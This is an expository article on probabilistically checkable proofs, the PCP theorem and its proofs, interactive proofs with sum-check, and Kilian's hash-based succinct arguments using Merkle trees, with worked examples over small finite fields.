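# Probabilistically checkable proofs, interactive oracle proofs and succinct arguments

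## What it means to check a proof by reading a few positions

A probabilistically checkable proof (PCP) is a proof written so that a reader can detect an error anywhere in it, with high probability, by looking at a few randomly chosen positions. Complexity theorists developed the idea around 1990, and cryptographers have since built on two related ideas. In an interactive oracle proof, the author writes the proof in several instalments and receives a random challenge between instalments. A succinct argument is a short certificate that a long computation ran correctly. All three help someone decide whether to believe the result of a long computation when it comes from a machine that is far more powerful than their own and that they have no reason to trust.

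The prover makes a claim, and the verifier checks it. The claim has to be formal. *Verifying computations without reexecuting them*, by Walfish and Blumberg, surveys the setting where the claim is "this program, run on this input, gives this output", and the verifier knows the program, the input (or a fingerprint of it) and the output. The obvious proof is a transcript that records every intermediate value. If the output is wrong, no valid transcript exists, so a verifier who checks every line will reject the claim. But checking every line takes as much work as running the program.

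The longest proofs in mathematics are also hard to check. *Checking Computations in Polylogarithmic Time* (Babai, Fortnow and colleagues, 1991) gives the example of the classification of the finite simple groups, whose proof was an estimated 15,000 pages long. Members of a large team had each proved some of the lemmas, and it seemed doubtful that any one person had checked them all.

### Prover, verifier and the two guarantees

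Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1985), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*, defined the prover and verifier in the form the field still uses. The prover has unlimited computing power and may follow any strategy. The verifier must finish in time polynomial in the length of the claim, but it can toss coins and ask questions. They compared an ordinary proof to one written in a book, and an interactive proof to one explained in class, where listeners can interrupt at the crucial points.

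Such a system needs two properties. Completeness means that the verifier always, or almost always, accepts a true claim from an honest prover. Soundness limits the probability that the verifier accepts a false claim, whatever the prover does. The highest such probability is called the soundness error. If the verifier reads the whole transcript, the soundness error is zero. All the systems that follow let the verifier read much less by allowing a soundness error slightly above zero.

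An example from the 1985 paper shows where the probability comes from. It uses the numbers below 15 that share no factor with 15, and keeps only remainders after division by 15. The squares of these numbers leave 1 or 4, so 2 is not a square. To convince the verifier of this, the prover must repeatedly identify the result of a hidden coin toss. In each round, the verifier secretly picks one of the numbers, r, and tosses a coin. On heads it sends the prover the remainder of r², which is 1 or 4, and on tails it sends the remainder of 2r², which is 2 or 8. A prover that can recognise squares can always tell how the coin landed. If the prover falsely claimed that 4 is not a square, the verifier would send the remainder of 4r² on tails. Heads and tails would then each give 1 or 4 equally often, so the prover could only guess. The chance of guessing correctly in twenty rounds out of twenty is 1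 in 1,048,576.

The game is pointless with a modulus of 15, because the verifier can list the squares itself. But nobody knows an efficient way to tell squares from non-squares when the modulus has several hundred digits and its factors are unknown, so in that case the game gives the verifier something it could not have worked out alone.

The journal version, *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989), makes explicit that the verifier has to trust only the randomness of its own coin tosses. It needs no assumptions about the prover, including what program the prover runs.

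### Why plain sampling fails

A verifier can use coin tosses to pick some steps of a transcript and check only those, but it will probably miss a single false step unless it checks most of the transcript. If one of 1,000,000 steps is false, a verifier that reads 1,000 different steps at random finds it with probability 0.1%. To find it with probability 99%, the verifier would have to read 990,000 different steps.

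Random reading is more effective when errors are common. If a fraction δ of the steps is false, k independent random readings find no false step with probability (1 − δ)^k. At δ = 1%, 459 readings find at least one false step with probability 99%.

| Share of false positions | Random readings that find one with probability 99% |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4,603 |
| 1% | 459 |
| 10% | 44 |
| 25% | 17 |

The formula does not include the length of the transcript, so if the share of false positions is the same, 459 or 44 readings are as likely to find a false position in a trillion steps as in a million.

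Walfish and Blumberg point out that auditing, or rechecking a small sample of a supplier's answers, works only if wrong answers are fairly frequent when they occur. Random hardware faults may meet that condition, but a prover who wants to deceive won't, because it needs only one false step. In a computation of a million steps, it can compute honestly up to step 500,000, write down one wrong value there, and compute honestly from that value to the end. The final output is then wrong, even though 999,999 of the steps were carried out correctly.

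So the prover has to rewrite the transcript in a format where any single error spreads over a constant fraction of the text. The rewritten proof is called a proof string, and reading one of its positions is called a query. Nearly all the mathematics of the subject is about spreading errors this way without making the string impractically long.

### Finite fields and error-correcting codes

The rewriting uses arithmetic in a finite field, a finite set of numbers in which addition, subtraction, multiplication and division (except by zero) all work. The simplest examples are the remainders after division by a prime. Modulo 17, the numbers are 0 to 16, and 9 + 12 = 21 becomes 4. Division works because every number except 0 can be multiplied by some number to give 1. For example, 5 × 7 = 35 leaves the remainder 1, so dividing by 5 is the same as multiplying by 7. Modulo 15, division by 3 fails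 because no multiple of 3 leaves the remainder 1. Computers can do finite field arithmetic without rounding error. The fields used in practice are much larger, but the rules are the same.

The Hamming distance between two strings of equal length is the number of positions in which they differ. An error-correcting code maps messages to longer strings, called codewords, so that any two codewords are a large Hamming distance apart. Engineers use such codes to repair damaged transmissions, because a received string with a few wrong symbols is still closer to the right codeword than to any other. Proof systems use them to make small differences easy to find by sampling, since two messages that differ in one symbol have codewords that differ in nearly every position.

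The code that matters most here is the Reed–Solomon code. To encode the message (3, 5, 2), read its symbols as the coefficients of the polynomial 3 + 5x + 2x² and write down the value of that polynomial, modulo 17, at x = 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 16:

3, 10, 4, 2, 4, 10, 3, 0, 1, 6, 15, 11, 11, 15, 6, 1, 0

Now change the last symbol of the message from 2 to 3. The polynomial becomes 3 + 5x + 3x², and the codeword becomes:

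3, 11, 8, 11, 3, 1, 5, 15, 14, 2, 13, 13, 2, 14, 15, 5, 1

The messages differ in one place out of three, but their codewords differ in 16 places out of 17. The rate of a code, written ρ, is the length of the message divided by the length of its encoding, which here is 3/17. Lowering the rate moves codewords further apart, but the prover then has to write a longer string.

The codewords are so far apart because two different polynomials of degree at most d agree at no more than d points. Their difference is a nonzero polynomial of degree at most d, and each point of agreement is one of its roots. Each root r contributes a factor (x − r), so there can be at most d roots. This holds in any field. In a field of size q, the two polynomials therefore differ at a randomly chosen point with probability at least 1 − d/q.

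For degree 2 modulo 17 that comes to 15/17, or about 88%. Larger fields give far better odds. Two different polynomials of degree one million, over a field of 2^64 elements, agree at a random point with probability below one in ten trillion. With several variables, a non-zero polynomial of total degree d vanishes on at most a fraction d/q of all the points. This version of the bound goes back to Jacob Schwartz, and Babai and colleagues used it in 1991.

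We can use the bound directly to check a multiplication. A prover multiplies two polynomials P and Q, each with half a million coefficients, and claims that the product is R. The verifier picks a random r, computes P(r), Q(r) and R(r), and tests whether P(r) × Q(r) = R(r). If even one coefficient of R is wrong, the two sides are different polynomials. They agree on at most a million points of the field, and the test fails at every other point.

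Encoding alone does not make a false transcript detectable, because a dishonest prover can correctly encode a transcript that contains one false step. The result is a codeword far from that of any true transcript, but the verifier has no true transcript to compare it with. The rules of the computation must therefore also be written as polynomial identities, such as P × Q = R, so that breaking one rule makes the two sides different polynomials, which disagree at almost every point. The verifier also needs some assurance that the string it is given is close to a codeword, because the agreement bound applies to polynomials and not to arbitrary tables of numbers.

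### From a conversation to a written proof

Such proofs grew out of interactive proofs, in which a prover and a verifier exchange messages. Babai, in *E-mail and the unexpected power of interaction*, recounts that he and the group of Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff proposed interactive proofs independently in the mid-1980s. In his version, Merlin, an all-powerful but untrusted prover, must convince Arthur, a verifier who has limited time, and Merlin sees all of Arthur's coin tosses. For some years the model seemed to be only a slight extension of ordinary proofs. Then, on 27 November 1989, Noam Nisan announced by e-mail a protocol with several provers for a counting problem believed to be far beyond such methods. By 13 December he, Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow and Howard Karloff had a protocol that needed only one prover. Adi Shamir soon extended the technique to every problem solvable with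 a polynomial amount of memory.

Their method forces a dishonest prover to support each false claim with another false claim about something smaller, until the verifier can check the last one without help. Babai and colleagues used a variant for sums, which a small example modulo 17 illustrates. Let f(x, y) = x² + 3xy + y + 2. The sum of f over the four points where x and y are each 0 or 1 is 15, but a dishonest prover claims it is 16.

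1. The verifier asks for the one-variable polynomial g(x) = f(x, 0) + f(x, 1). The true answer is 2x² + 3x + 5, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 15, which would give the lie away. The prover has to send something else, say 2x² + 4x + 5, whose values add up to 16.
2. The verifier draws x = 9 at random. The false polynomial gives 16 there and the true one gives 7. The prover is now stuck with a false claim about a shorter sum, namely that f(9, 0) + f(9, 1) = 16.
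3. The verifier asks for f(9, y) as a polynomial in y. The truth is 11y + 15. The prover again needs values at 0 and 1 that add up to 16, and sends 3y + 15.
4. The verifier draws y = 4. The false polynomial gives 10. The verifier computes f(9, 4) itself, gets 8, and rejects.

The prover escapes detection only if a random draw hits a point where the false polynomial agrees with the true one. By the agreement bound, the probability of this is at most 2/17 in the first round and 1/17 in the second, so at most 3/17 in total. With m variables, degree at most d in each and a field of size q, the soundness error is at most dm/q. With 100 variables, the sum has 2^100 terms, but checking it takes only 100 rounds.

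In *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols*, Babai, Fortnow and Lund studied a verifier that cross-checks the answers of two provers who cannot talk to each other. Earlier work had shown that this is equivalent to the verifier consulting a table of answers fixed in advance. Babai, Fortnow and Lund suggested thinking of the table as a very long proof that can be checked quickly, and they proved that a polynomial-time verifier can in this way check claims whose ordinary proofs are exponentially long. They attributed the apparent gain over a single interactive prover to one difference, which is that the prover can adapt its answers to earlier questions and the table cannot.

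The 1991 paper scaled this down from exponentially long proofs to computations that people might run. Later authors often quote the claim in its abstract that "a single reliable PC can monitor the operation of a herd of supercomputers", even if the supercomputers run unreliable software on untested hardware. Only the small checking device has to be trustworthy, and the same device works for all problems.

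In the formal result, a computation that takes t steps to check in the ordinary way becomes a proof string that the prover can write in about t^(1+ε) steps, for any fixed ε > 0. The verifier's time grows only as a power of log t. A smaller ε shortens the string but raises that power. Logarithms stay small even for very large inputs. Babai and colleagues note that the logarithm of the number of particles in the visible universe is below 300. Their construction also spreads errors through the proof, which plain sampling does not do. It first builds a set of tables that a single wrong bit can invalidate, then encodes them so that one such bit leaves the final string more than 10% away from every correct proof.

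The statement itself, including the input and the output, must also be written in an error-correcting code. Otherwise a prover could supply a flawless proof of a slightly different statement, with one digit of the output changed, and a verifier that reads only a few positions would not notice the difference. Acceptance establishes the truth of the one properly encoded statement closest to what the verifier was given. The PCP theorem, which followed within about a year, reduced the number of bits the verifier reads from the proof to a constant.

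This assumes that the proof string is fixed before the verifier chooses its queries. Walfish and Blumberg call this "the element of surprise", because a prover who knows the queries in advance can arrange its answers to fit them. A prover who never wrote the string down can cheat in a similar way, by letting later answers depend on earlier questions. Babai and colleagues proposed running a second copy of the prover's program, asking it one of the questions, chosen at random, and rejecting if the two answers differ. This works as long as the copies cannot communicate, which is hard to guarantee when somebody else owns both machines.

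A cryptographic hash function can hold a single prover to its string. It turns an input of any length into a short string of fixed length, commonly 256 bits. It is collision-resistant if nobody with realistic computing power can find two different inputs with the same output, even though such pairs exist. A prover that sends a hash of the whole proof string before it learns the queries cannot change the string afterwards without finding such a pair. Practical systems arrange the hashes in a Merkle tree, which lets the prover reveal single positions without sending the rest of the string, according to ZKProof, an initiative that works on standards for cryptographic proofs. Soundness then depends on the prover having limited computing power, an assumption that the 1991 construction did not need.

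## The PCP theorem and how such a proof is built

The PCP theorem, which brought the verifier's queries down to a constant number, usually takes the form NP = PCP[O(log n), O(1)].

NP is the class of claims that, when true, have short proofs that a computer can check quickly by reading them in full. Both the length of the proof and the time to check it are polynomial in the length of the claim. One example is the claim that a logical formula is satisfied by some choice of true and false for its variables, where the choice itself is the proof. *On Dinur's Proof of the PCP Theorem* (Radhakrishnan and Sudan, 2006) gives another example, the claim that a theorem has a proof below a certain length in a fixed system of formal logic.

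*Probabilistic Checking of Proofs* (Arora and Safra, 1998) introduced the notation on the right-hand side. The first entry is the number of coin tosses the verifier makes and the second is the number of queries, each up to a constant factor. The verifier must accept an honest proof string for every outcome of the coin tosses, and the soundness error may be at most 1/2. Twenty rounds with fresh coin tosses reduce that error to less than one in a million, as in the game with hidden coin tosses.

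The logarithm in the first entry keeps the proof string short. A verifier that tosses 3·log₂ n coins has n³ possible runs. If each run reads 10 positions, together they read at most 10n³ positions, and the prover can leave out the rest. Arora and Safra also explain why the two entries cannot both grow more slowly than log n unless P = NP, which would mean that every claim with an easily checked proof is also easy to decide without a proof. Ordinary proof checking is PCP[0, poly(n)] in this notation, because the verifier tosses no coins and reads the whole proof.

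Neither entry measures the verifier's running time, which stays polynomial because the verifier has to read at least the claim. Arora and Safra reduced the number of queries to slightly more than the square root of log n. Sanjeev Arora, Carsten Lund, Rajeev Motwani, Madhu Sudan and Mario Szegedy reduced it to a constant soon afterwards.

### The theorem as a statement about formulas

The theorem can be stated equivalently in terms of constraints on variables, without a prover or verifier. For a given claim, each sequence of coin tosses the verifier could make determines a few positions of the proof string to read and a rule for accepting what they contain. If we treat the positions as variables, each rule becomes a constraint on a few variables, and there are only polynomially many constraints. A proof string is then an assignment to the variables, and the fraction of constraints it violates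 is exactly the probability that the verifier rejects it. If the claim is true, some assignment satisfies every constraint, and if it is false, every assignment violates at least half of them.

A standard translation turns each constraint into a fixed number of clauses with three variables each, such as "x or y or not z". A constraint on 10 bits needs at most 8,192 such clauses, so if every assignment violates at least half of the constraints, it also violates at least 1/16,384 of the clauses. *More Hardness of Approximation, Proof of PCP Mini* (Bun, 2023) states the result in this form: it is NP-hard to distinguish a satisfiable formula from one in which every assignment violates at least a constant fraction of the clauses. NP-hard means that an efficient method for this task would solve every problem in NP efficiently. Conversely, such a gap gives a PCP directly, in which the prover writes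 down an assignment and the verifier picks a random clause and reads its three variables.

Before the PCP theorem was proved, researchers had reason to doubt that such a gap was possible. Arora and Barak's *Computational Complexity* quotes Papadimitriou and Yannakakis, who wrote in 1988 that computation is "an inherently unstable, non-robust mathematical object", since an insignificant change can turn a rejecting computation into an accepting one. Plain sampling runs into the same difficulty when it misses a single false step.

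### The simplest such proof

A much weaker PCP fits on a page and already contains most of the ideas. It proves that a system of quadratic equations has a solution in bits, where 1 + 1 = 0. Any circuit translates into such a system. An AND gate with inputs x and y and output z becomes z = xy, and a NOT gate becomes z = 1 + x. (The translation needs an explicit rule for every gate, and the theorem fails for computations that consult a black-box judge, which answers questions but has no rule that anyone can inspect.) Three equations in three unknowns will serve as an example:

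u₁u₃ = 1

u₁u₂ + u₃ = 1

u₂u₃ + u₂ = 0

The assignment (1, 0, 1) solves them. For every selection a of the unknowns, its Hadamard encoding lists the sum of the selected bits, f(a) = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + a₃u₃. For example, the selection 110 picks u₁ and u₂, so its entry is 1 + 0 = 1.

| a | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(a) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

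The codeword is 01011010. Any other assignment gives a codeword that differs from it in exactly half of the positions.

A dishonest prover may send a table that is not a codeword. The verifier therefore picks two selections a and b at random and tests whether f(a) + f(b) = f(a + b), adding the selections bit by bit. Every codeword passes, because f is a sum. For a = 011 and b = 110, a + b is 101, and f(a) + f(b) = 1 + 1 = 0, which matches the table's entry at 101. If the prover flips only that entry, the test fails for 18 of the 64 pairs (a, b), or 28%.

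In general, the test passes with probability at most the share of positions where the table agrees with its closest codeword. For each codeword, let c be the share of positions where the table agrees with it minus the share where it disagrees. The squares of these numbers add up to 1, and the test passes with probability ½ + ½·Σc³. Since Σc³ is at most the largest c times Σc², it is at most the largest c. The test therefore passes with probability at most ½ + ½·(largest c), which is the share of positions where the table agrees with its closest codeword.

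A table that passes the test may still have a few wrong entries, and the verifier may need one of them. To learn the value at a, the verifier uses self-correction: instead of reading f(a) directly, it picks a random r and computes f(r) + f(r + a). Each of the two positions is uniformly random on its own, so if a fraction δ of the table is wrong, the result is wrong with probability at most 2δ. In the table with the flipped entry at 101, the verifier recovers the true value there for six of the eight choices of r.

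To check quadratic equations, the verifier also needs products of unknowns. The prover supplies a second table, g, which is the Hadamard encoding of all n² products uᵢuⱼ. For three unknowns it has 2⁹ = 512 entries. A full run then consists of these checks:

1. The verifier runs the linearity test on f and on g, with three queries each.
2. It checks that g holds the products of the bits encoded in f. It picks random a and b and compares f(a)·f(b) with the entry of g that selects every product uᵢuⱼ for which aᵢ and bⱼ are both 1. It reads that entry by self-correction, which makes four queries in all. If g encodes anything else, the two sides differ for at least a quarter of all pairs.
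3. It adds up a random subset of the equations. The sum is again a quadratic equation, and one self-corrected entry of g, at a cost of two queries, gives the value of its left-hand side. Here u² = u, so the linear terms count as products too. An assignment that violates even one equation violates half of all such sums.

The run takes 12 queries. Suppose no solution exists. If either table disagrees with every codeword on more than 5% of its positions, the linearity test rejects with probability above 5%. Otherwise, the product check catches a wrong g with probability at least 25% − 20% = 5%, where 25% is the minimum chance without faulty entries and 20% is the maximum chance that faulty entries affect the check. If g is right, the last check rejects with probability at least 50% − 10% = 40%. Each run therefore rejects a false claim with probability at least 5%, so 14 runs, or 168 queries,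 bring the soundness error below 1/2. These figures do not depend on the number of unknowns.

This construction can't prove the PCP theorem by itself because its proof string is too long. The string has 2ⁿ + 2^(n²) bits, which is 520 for the example with three unknowns. With 18 unknowns, it exceeds the number of particles in the visible universe. The verifier also has to toss on the order of n² coins to pick its positions, as *NP ⊆ PCP [poly, O(1)]* (Harsha and Cotter, 2007) notes, but the PCP theorem allows only on the order of log n. The proof of the full theorem still uses this construction, but only on very small statements.

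### The algebraic proof

The Hadamard encoding is long because it evaluates a polynomial of degree 1 in n variables at every point. The original proof of the theorem uses a polynomial of higher degree in far fewer variables. Suppose the assignment has a million bits, each with a six-digit address, so that the bits fill a six-dimensional cube with ten places along each side. Modulo the prime 10,007, exactly one polynomial A in six variables, of degree at most 9 in each, equals the corresponding bit at every address. The prover lists the values of A at all 10,007⁶ points. This table has about 10²⁴ entries, the fourth power of the assignment's length, whereas the first Hadamard table alone would need 2^1,000,000. The total degree of A is at most 54, so the tables for two different assignments agree on at most 0.54% of the points.

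The verifier must then check that the table comes from a low-degree polynomial. A restricted to any line in the six-dimensional space is a polynomial in one variable of degree at most 54. The prover adds a second table that gives the 55 coefficients for every line. The verifier picks a random line and a random point on it, and checks that the line's polynomial and the main table give the same value there. If a table passes this test nearly always, it agrees with a single low-degree polynomial at nearly every point, though this is much harder to prove than the corresponding fact about the linearity test. Self-correction works as before, with the verifier reading a random line through the point it needs.

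The verifier must still check that the assignment satisfies the formula. For clauses of the form "xᵢ or xⱼ or xₖ", let C(i, j, k) be a polynomial that equals 1 if the formula contains that clause and 0 if it does not. The product C(i, j, k)·(1 − A(i))·(1 − A(j))·(1 − A(k)) is 1 if the clause exists and fails, and 0 otherwise. For a negated variable, A(i) replaces 1 − A(i). A satisfying assignment makes the product 0 for all 10¹⁸ triples of addresses. A few coin tosses determine a weight for each product, and the verifier checks whether the weighted sum is 0. Sum-check, the method used in the example modulo 17, reduces this sum in 18 rounds to the value of the product at one random point. To compute that value, the verifier needs A at only three points. A written proof can't respond to challenges, so the prover writes down in advance the reply to every possible sequence of them. A false claim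 that the sum is 0 passes all 18 rounds with probability at most about 5%.

With these numbers, one run reads roughly 10,000 bits. This count grows as a power of log n, and reducing it to a constant requires another idea, proof composition, which Arora and Safra introduced. Once the verifier has tossed its coins, it only has to do a small computation on those 10,000 bits to decide whether to accept. The prover can prove the result of that computation too. For every coin sequence, the proof string then contains an inner PCP for the claim that the bits at the corresponding positions would make the verifier accept, and the verifier reads a few bits of this inner proof. Using the algebraic PCP as its own inner proof reduces the count to a power of log log n. The statement is then small enough for the Hadamard proof to serve as the innermost layer, because a proof length exponential in a power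 of log log n still grows more slowly than n.

In composition, the inner proofs for different coin sequences might each be correct about a different assignment, so Dinur (2007), in *The PCP Theorem by Gap Amplification*, uses inner proofs that share the variables they refer to. The outer verifier must also choose all the positions it will read before it reads any of them, since the prover has to know which bits each inner proof concerns. For the same reason, the algebraic proof first bundles its many queries into a constant number of longer ones. Each layer of composition lowers the share of failing checks by a constant factor, which is harmless for a few layers. Radhakrishnan and Sudan estimate that the verifier of the resulting proof queries around a million bits for a soundness error of about 1/2.

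### Dinur's proof by gap doubling

Dinur's proof starts from the formula side of the equivalence and works with a constraint graph. Every vertex takes a value from a small alphabet, and every edge has a list of the pairs of values it allows. In three-colouring, for example, each edge allows the six of the nine colour pairs in which the colours differ. The gap is the smallest fraction of edges that any assignment violates. It is 0 if some assignment satisfies every edge. Otherwise every assignment violates at least one edge, and in a graph with a million edges the gap may be as small as one in a million.

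Radhakrishnan and Sudan contrast the two approaches. The algebraic proof creates a large gap at once, over a large alphabet, and then shrinks the alphabet. Dinur keeps the alphabet fixed and repeatedly doubles the gap. Each round changes the graph in three steps.

1. *Preparation.* Each vertex becomes a cloud of copies, one for each of its edges, and new edges inside the cloud demand that the copies have equal values. These edges form an expander, a sparse graph in which any set of up to half the vertices has many edges leading out of it, so a prover who gives the copies different values violates many of them. A further set of expander edges, which allow every pair of values, connects the whole graph. The gap falls by a constant factor.
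2. *Powering.* The vertices stay, and every walk of t steps becomes an edge between its two ends. Each vertex now holds an opinion on the values of all the vertices within about t/2 steps. The constraint on a new edge is that the opinions at its two ends agree wherever they overlap and satisfy the old constraints between them. One bad edge in the old graph lies on many walks, and because the graph is an expander, the walks do not crowd onto the same few bad edges. The gap grows by a factor of order √t. But the alphabet grows too. With three colours and ten vertices in reach, a vertex can hold 3¹⁰ = 59,049 different opinions.
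3. *Composition.* An inner PCP replaces each constraint over the large alphabet by a small system of constraints over an alphabet of eight symbols. The inner proof may be as wasteful as the Hadamard proof, because the size of each constraint does not depend on n. The gap again falls by a constant factor.

The proof works because the loss in the third step is the same however large the alphabet has become. Dinur can therefore choose t large enough that the gain from powering outweighs both losses and the gap still doubles each round. A gap that starts at one in 1,000,000 would be 6.6% after 16 doublings and 13.1% after 17. This example assumes that the gap keeps doubling, but Dinur guarantees that only up to some small constant α. From there, the verifier reaches 1/2 by checking several random constraints at once. Each round multiplies the size of the graph by a constant, so about log n rounds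 multiply it by a polynomial in n.

### How few queries, and how short a proof

Johan Håstad settled how few bits the verifier has to read. His verifier reads three bits of the proof and checks whether their sum is even or odd, with the required parity determined by its coin flips. It accepts a correct proof with probability 1 − ε and a proof of a false claim with probability at most 1/2 + ε, for any ε > 0. Such a simple check requires the small loss of completeness, because a system of linear equations that has an exact solution is easy to solve. Håstad also determined the gap for formulas whose clauses each have three different variables. A random assignment satisfies 7/8 of these clauses on average, and it is NP-hard to tell a satisfiable formula from one in which no assignment satisfies more than 7/8 + ε of the clauses.

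The other measure is the length of the proof string. *Small PCPs with low query complexity* gives a proof of length n^(3+o(1)) that can be checked with 16 queries. Eli Ben-Sasson and Madhu Sudan reduced the length to quasilinear, that is, n times a power of log n, but the number of queries grew as a power of log n. Dinur started from their construction. Its gap is already one over a power of log n, so about log log n doublings are enough. Her proof strings have quasilinear length and can be checked with a constant number of queries.

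The graph powering in her method cannot push the soundness error of a two-query proof below 1/2, according to a result by Andrej Bogdanov cited in *Quasi-Linear Size PCPs with Small Soundness from HDX* (Bafna, Minzer and colleagues, 2024). Repeating the verifier's check lowers the error but takes more queries, and many results on the difficulty of approximation need proofs with exactly two queries and a small error. Parallel repetition keeps two queries by letting each symbol answer t old queries together, but it raises the proof's length to the power t. Even if every repetition multiplied the error by 0.99, getting it down to 1% would take 459 repetitions and a proof of length n⁴⁵⁹. Dana Moshkovitz and Ran Raz avoided this growth in length with low-degree tests and a new form of composition, but their proofs were still longer than quasilinear.

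Bafna and colleagues closed the gap by constructing, for any constant soundness error δ > 0, proofs of length n·(log n)^C with two queries, where the constant C and the size of the alphabet depend on δ. They first move the constraints onto a high-dimensional expander, a sparse graph whose triangles and larger cliques are also well connected. An edge of the old constraint graph may have no counterpart in the new one, so values have to travel between distant vertices. For this they use routing methods from fault-tolerant distributed computing that work even if an adversary corrupts a small share of the connections. Then they lower the soundness error by grouping vertices into a sparse family of overlapping sets and comparing the answers where two sets overlap. Finally, composition shrinks the alphabet. *3-Query RLDCs are Strictly Stronger than 3-Query LDCs* (2025), a paper on codes that allow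 single symbols to be recovered from a few queries, follows the same construction step by step to obtain quasilinear PCPs with a stronger form of soundness.

The short length also strengthens the theorem's consequences for approximation. The exponential time hypothesis assumes that solving 3SAT, the satisfiability problem for three-variable clauses, takes time exponential in n. Under this assumption, Bafna and colleagues conclude that even distinguishing satisfiable formulas from those in which at most a 7/8 + ε fraction of the clauses can be satisfied at once takes time 2^(n/(log n)^C), which is nearly as long. A longer PCP would give a weaker bound, because the hard formulas it produces are larger.

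| Construction | Queries | Length of the proof string | Soundness error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hadamard tables | 168 bits | 2ⁿ + 2^(n²) | below 1/2 |
| Original algebraic proof | about a million bits | polynomial in n | about 1/2 |
| Sixteen-query proof | 16 bits | n^(3+o(1)) | just above 1/2 |
| Gap doubling from a quasilinear start | 2 symbols | n·(log n)^O(1) | a constant below 1 |
| Moshkovitz and Raz | 2 symbols | n·2^O(√log n) | any constant above 0 |
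| High-dimensional expanders | 2 symbols | n·(log n)^C | any constant above 0 |

Nobody knows a PCP of linear length with a constant number of queries. In their October 2026 preprint *Zero Knowledge for Free up to Linear Query Bounds*, Park and Fan give the shortest known length for a computation of T steps as T times a power of log T. Their own PCPs also have length of this form, and they reveal nothing except the truth of the claim to anyone who reads at most about T positions. Park and Fan developed the paper's proofs with extensive AI assistance and checked them themselves.

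Asymptotic notation hides how large these proofs are. For a computation of T = 2⁴⁰ steps, about a trillion, even a factor of (log₂ T)⁵ multiplies the length by about 100 million, and Park and Fan describe the exponent in their construction as very large. They also worked through Dinur's amplification, repaired six points in the printed proofs, and found that with her constants their verifier makes at least 10¹³ queries. At one bit per query, it would read more than a terabyte regardless of the proof's length. Interaction can avoid both problems and even allows proof strings of linear length.

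## Kilian's and Micali's arguments: committing to the proof with a hash

A PCP verifier could store the proof string to stop the prover from changing it, but a string of 2³⁰ 64-bit numbers takes up 8.6 GB, and a weak verifier may not have room for it. Instead, the prover can keep the string and send a hash of it before learning the queries. Joe Kilian built a complete protocol on this idea in *A Note on Efficient Zero-Knowledge Proofs and Arguments* (1992).

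### Merkle trees

With a single hash of the whole string, the verifier would need the whole string to check even one position, so Kilian used a Merkle tree, which Ralph Merkle had invented in 1979. Take a string of eight symbols, s₀ to s₇, and a hash function H. The prover hashes every symbol, then hashes the results in neighbouring pairs, and goes on pairing until only one hash, the root, remains. To open position 5, it sends the symbol s₅ and three hashes: the hash of s₄, the one above s₆ and s₇, and the one above s₀ to s₃. The verifier then recomputes the path from the symbol to the root:

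h₅ = H(s₅)

h₄₅ = H(h₄, h₅)

h₄₋₇ = H(h₄₅, h₆₇)

root = H(h₀₋₃, h₄₋₇)

It accepts the symbol if the last value equals the root it received earlier.

Suppose a prover could open position 5 as two different symbols under the same root. The two paths start from different inputs and end in the same value, so at some step two different inputs to H must give the same output. Such a pair is called a collision, and H is chosen to be collision-resistant.

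With 2³⁰ positions, the tree has 30 levels below the root. At 32 bytes per hash, the path for one query takes 960 bytes, and 100 queries take about 96 kB. Paths that meet near the root can share hashes, which lowers the expected total for 100 random positions to about 72 kB. The verifier computes about 3,100 hashes and the prover about two billion. A string a thousand times longer would add only ten levels, or 320 bytes per query.

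### Kilian's four messages

1. The verifier picks a random key for the hash function and sends it. A prover might already know a collision for a function that never changes. A fresh key forces it to find a collision after the conversation has begun.
2. The prover writes the PCP, builds the Merkle tree and sends the root.
3. The verifier tosses the coins that the PCP verifier would toss and sends the results.
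4. The prover works out which positions those coins select, and sends their contents with their paths. The verifier checks the paths and then applies the PCP's own test to the contents.

The verifier never stores the string and has no secrets. Everything it sends is random.

A prover with unlimited computing power could find collisions and open the same position in different ways, so cryptographers call the protocol an argument instead of a proof. The restriction to provers with limited computing power seems unavoidable. Goldreich and Håstad showed in 1998 that a short conversation of this kind that was sound against unlimited provers would give a fast algorithm for the problem itself, and nobody expects one for all of NP.

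A succinct argument may not need full collision resistance. On the podcast Zero Knowledge, the cryptographer Eylon Yogev describes one that he and his co-authors built from a weaker kind of hash function. With this kind, it may be easy to find two inputs with the same hash, as long as it is hard to find some larger number of inputs that all share one hash. A plain Merkle tree fails with such a function, so they had to replace the tree. It is an open question whether a one-way function, which is merely hard to invert, would be enough.

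### How the security proof recovers the string

Collision resistance alone is not enough to guarantee soundness, because a dishonest prover may never have written a complete string and could have made up parts of the tree. The security proof has to show that any prover who often succeeds could be used to produce either a convincing string or a collision.

To prove soundness, we run the prover's program until it has sent the root and save its state. We then send random coins and record which symbols the prover reveals, and repeat this many times from the saved state with fresh coins. If two runs reveal different symbols at the same position, their authentication paths contain a hash collision. Otherwise, the revealed symbols fit together into one string, which the PCP verifier accepts about as often as the prover succeeded in the protocol. If the claim is false, the soundness of the PCP limits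 how often that can happen.

In Kilian's protocol, this rewinding is only a step in a mathematical argument. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026), Guan, Kalai and colleagues let a real verifier rewind a prover that runs on the verifier's own machine.

The number of runs determines how strong the hash function has to be. Let the string have l positions. After about l/ε runs, the positions that have never come up are so rarely queried that together they affect the result with probability of only about ε. Kilian had sketched his analysis informally, and a detailed one by Barak and Goldreich in 2008 covered only PCPs with special properties. Chiesa, Dall’Agnol and colleagues (2024), in *On the Security of Succinct Interactive Arguments from Vector Commitments*, proved a bound for every PCP:

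soundness error ≤ (error of the PCP) + (probability of finding a collision) + ε

Here the search for a collision may take up to 4l/ε times as long as the prover's computation, where we can choose ε freely.

They work through an example in which no prover that takes 2⁶⁰ steps should succeed with probability above 2⁻⁴⁰, about one in a trillion. The PCP has 2³⁰ positions and an error of 2⁻⁴², and they also set ε to 2⁻⁴². The search may then take 2¹³⁴ steps, and even an ideal hash function needs a 309-bit output to withstand it. With a 256-bit hash, the best choice of ε in the same formula guarantees only that the error is at most about one in nine million.

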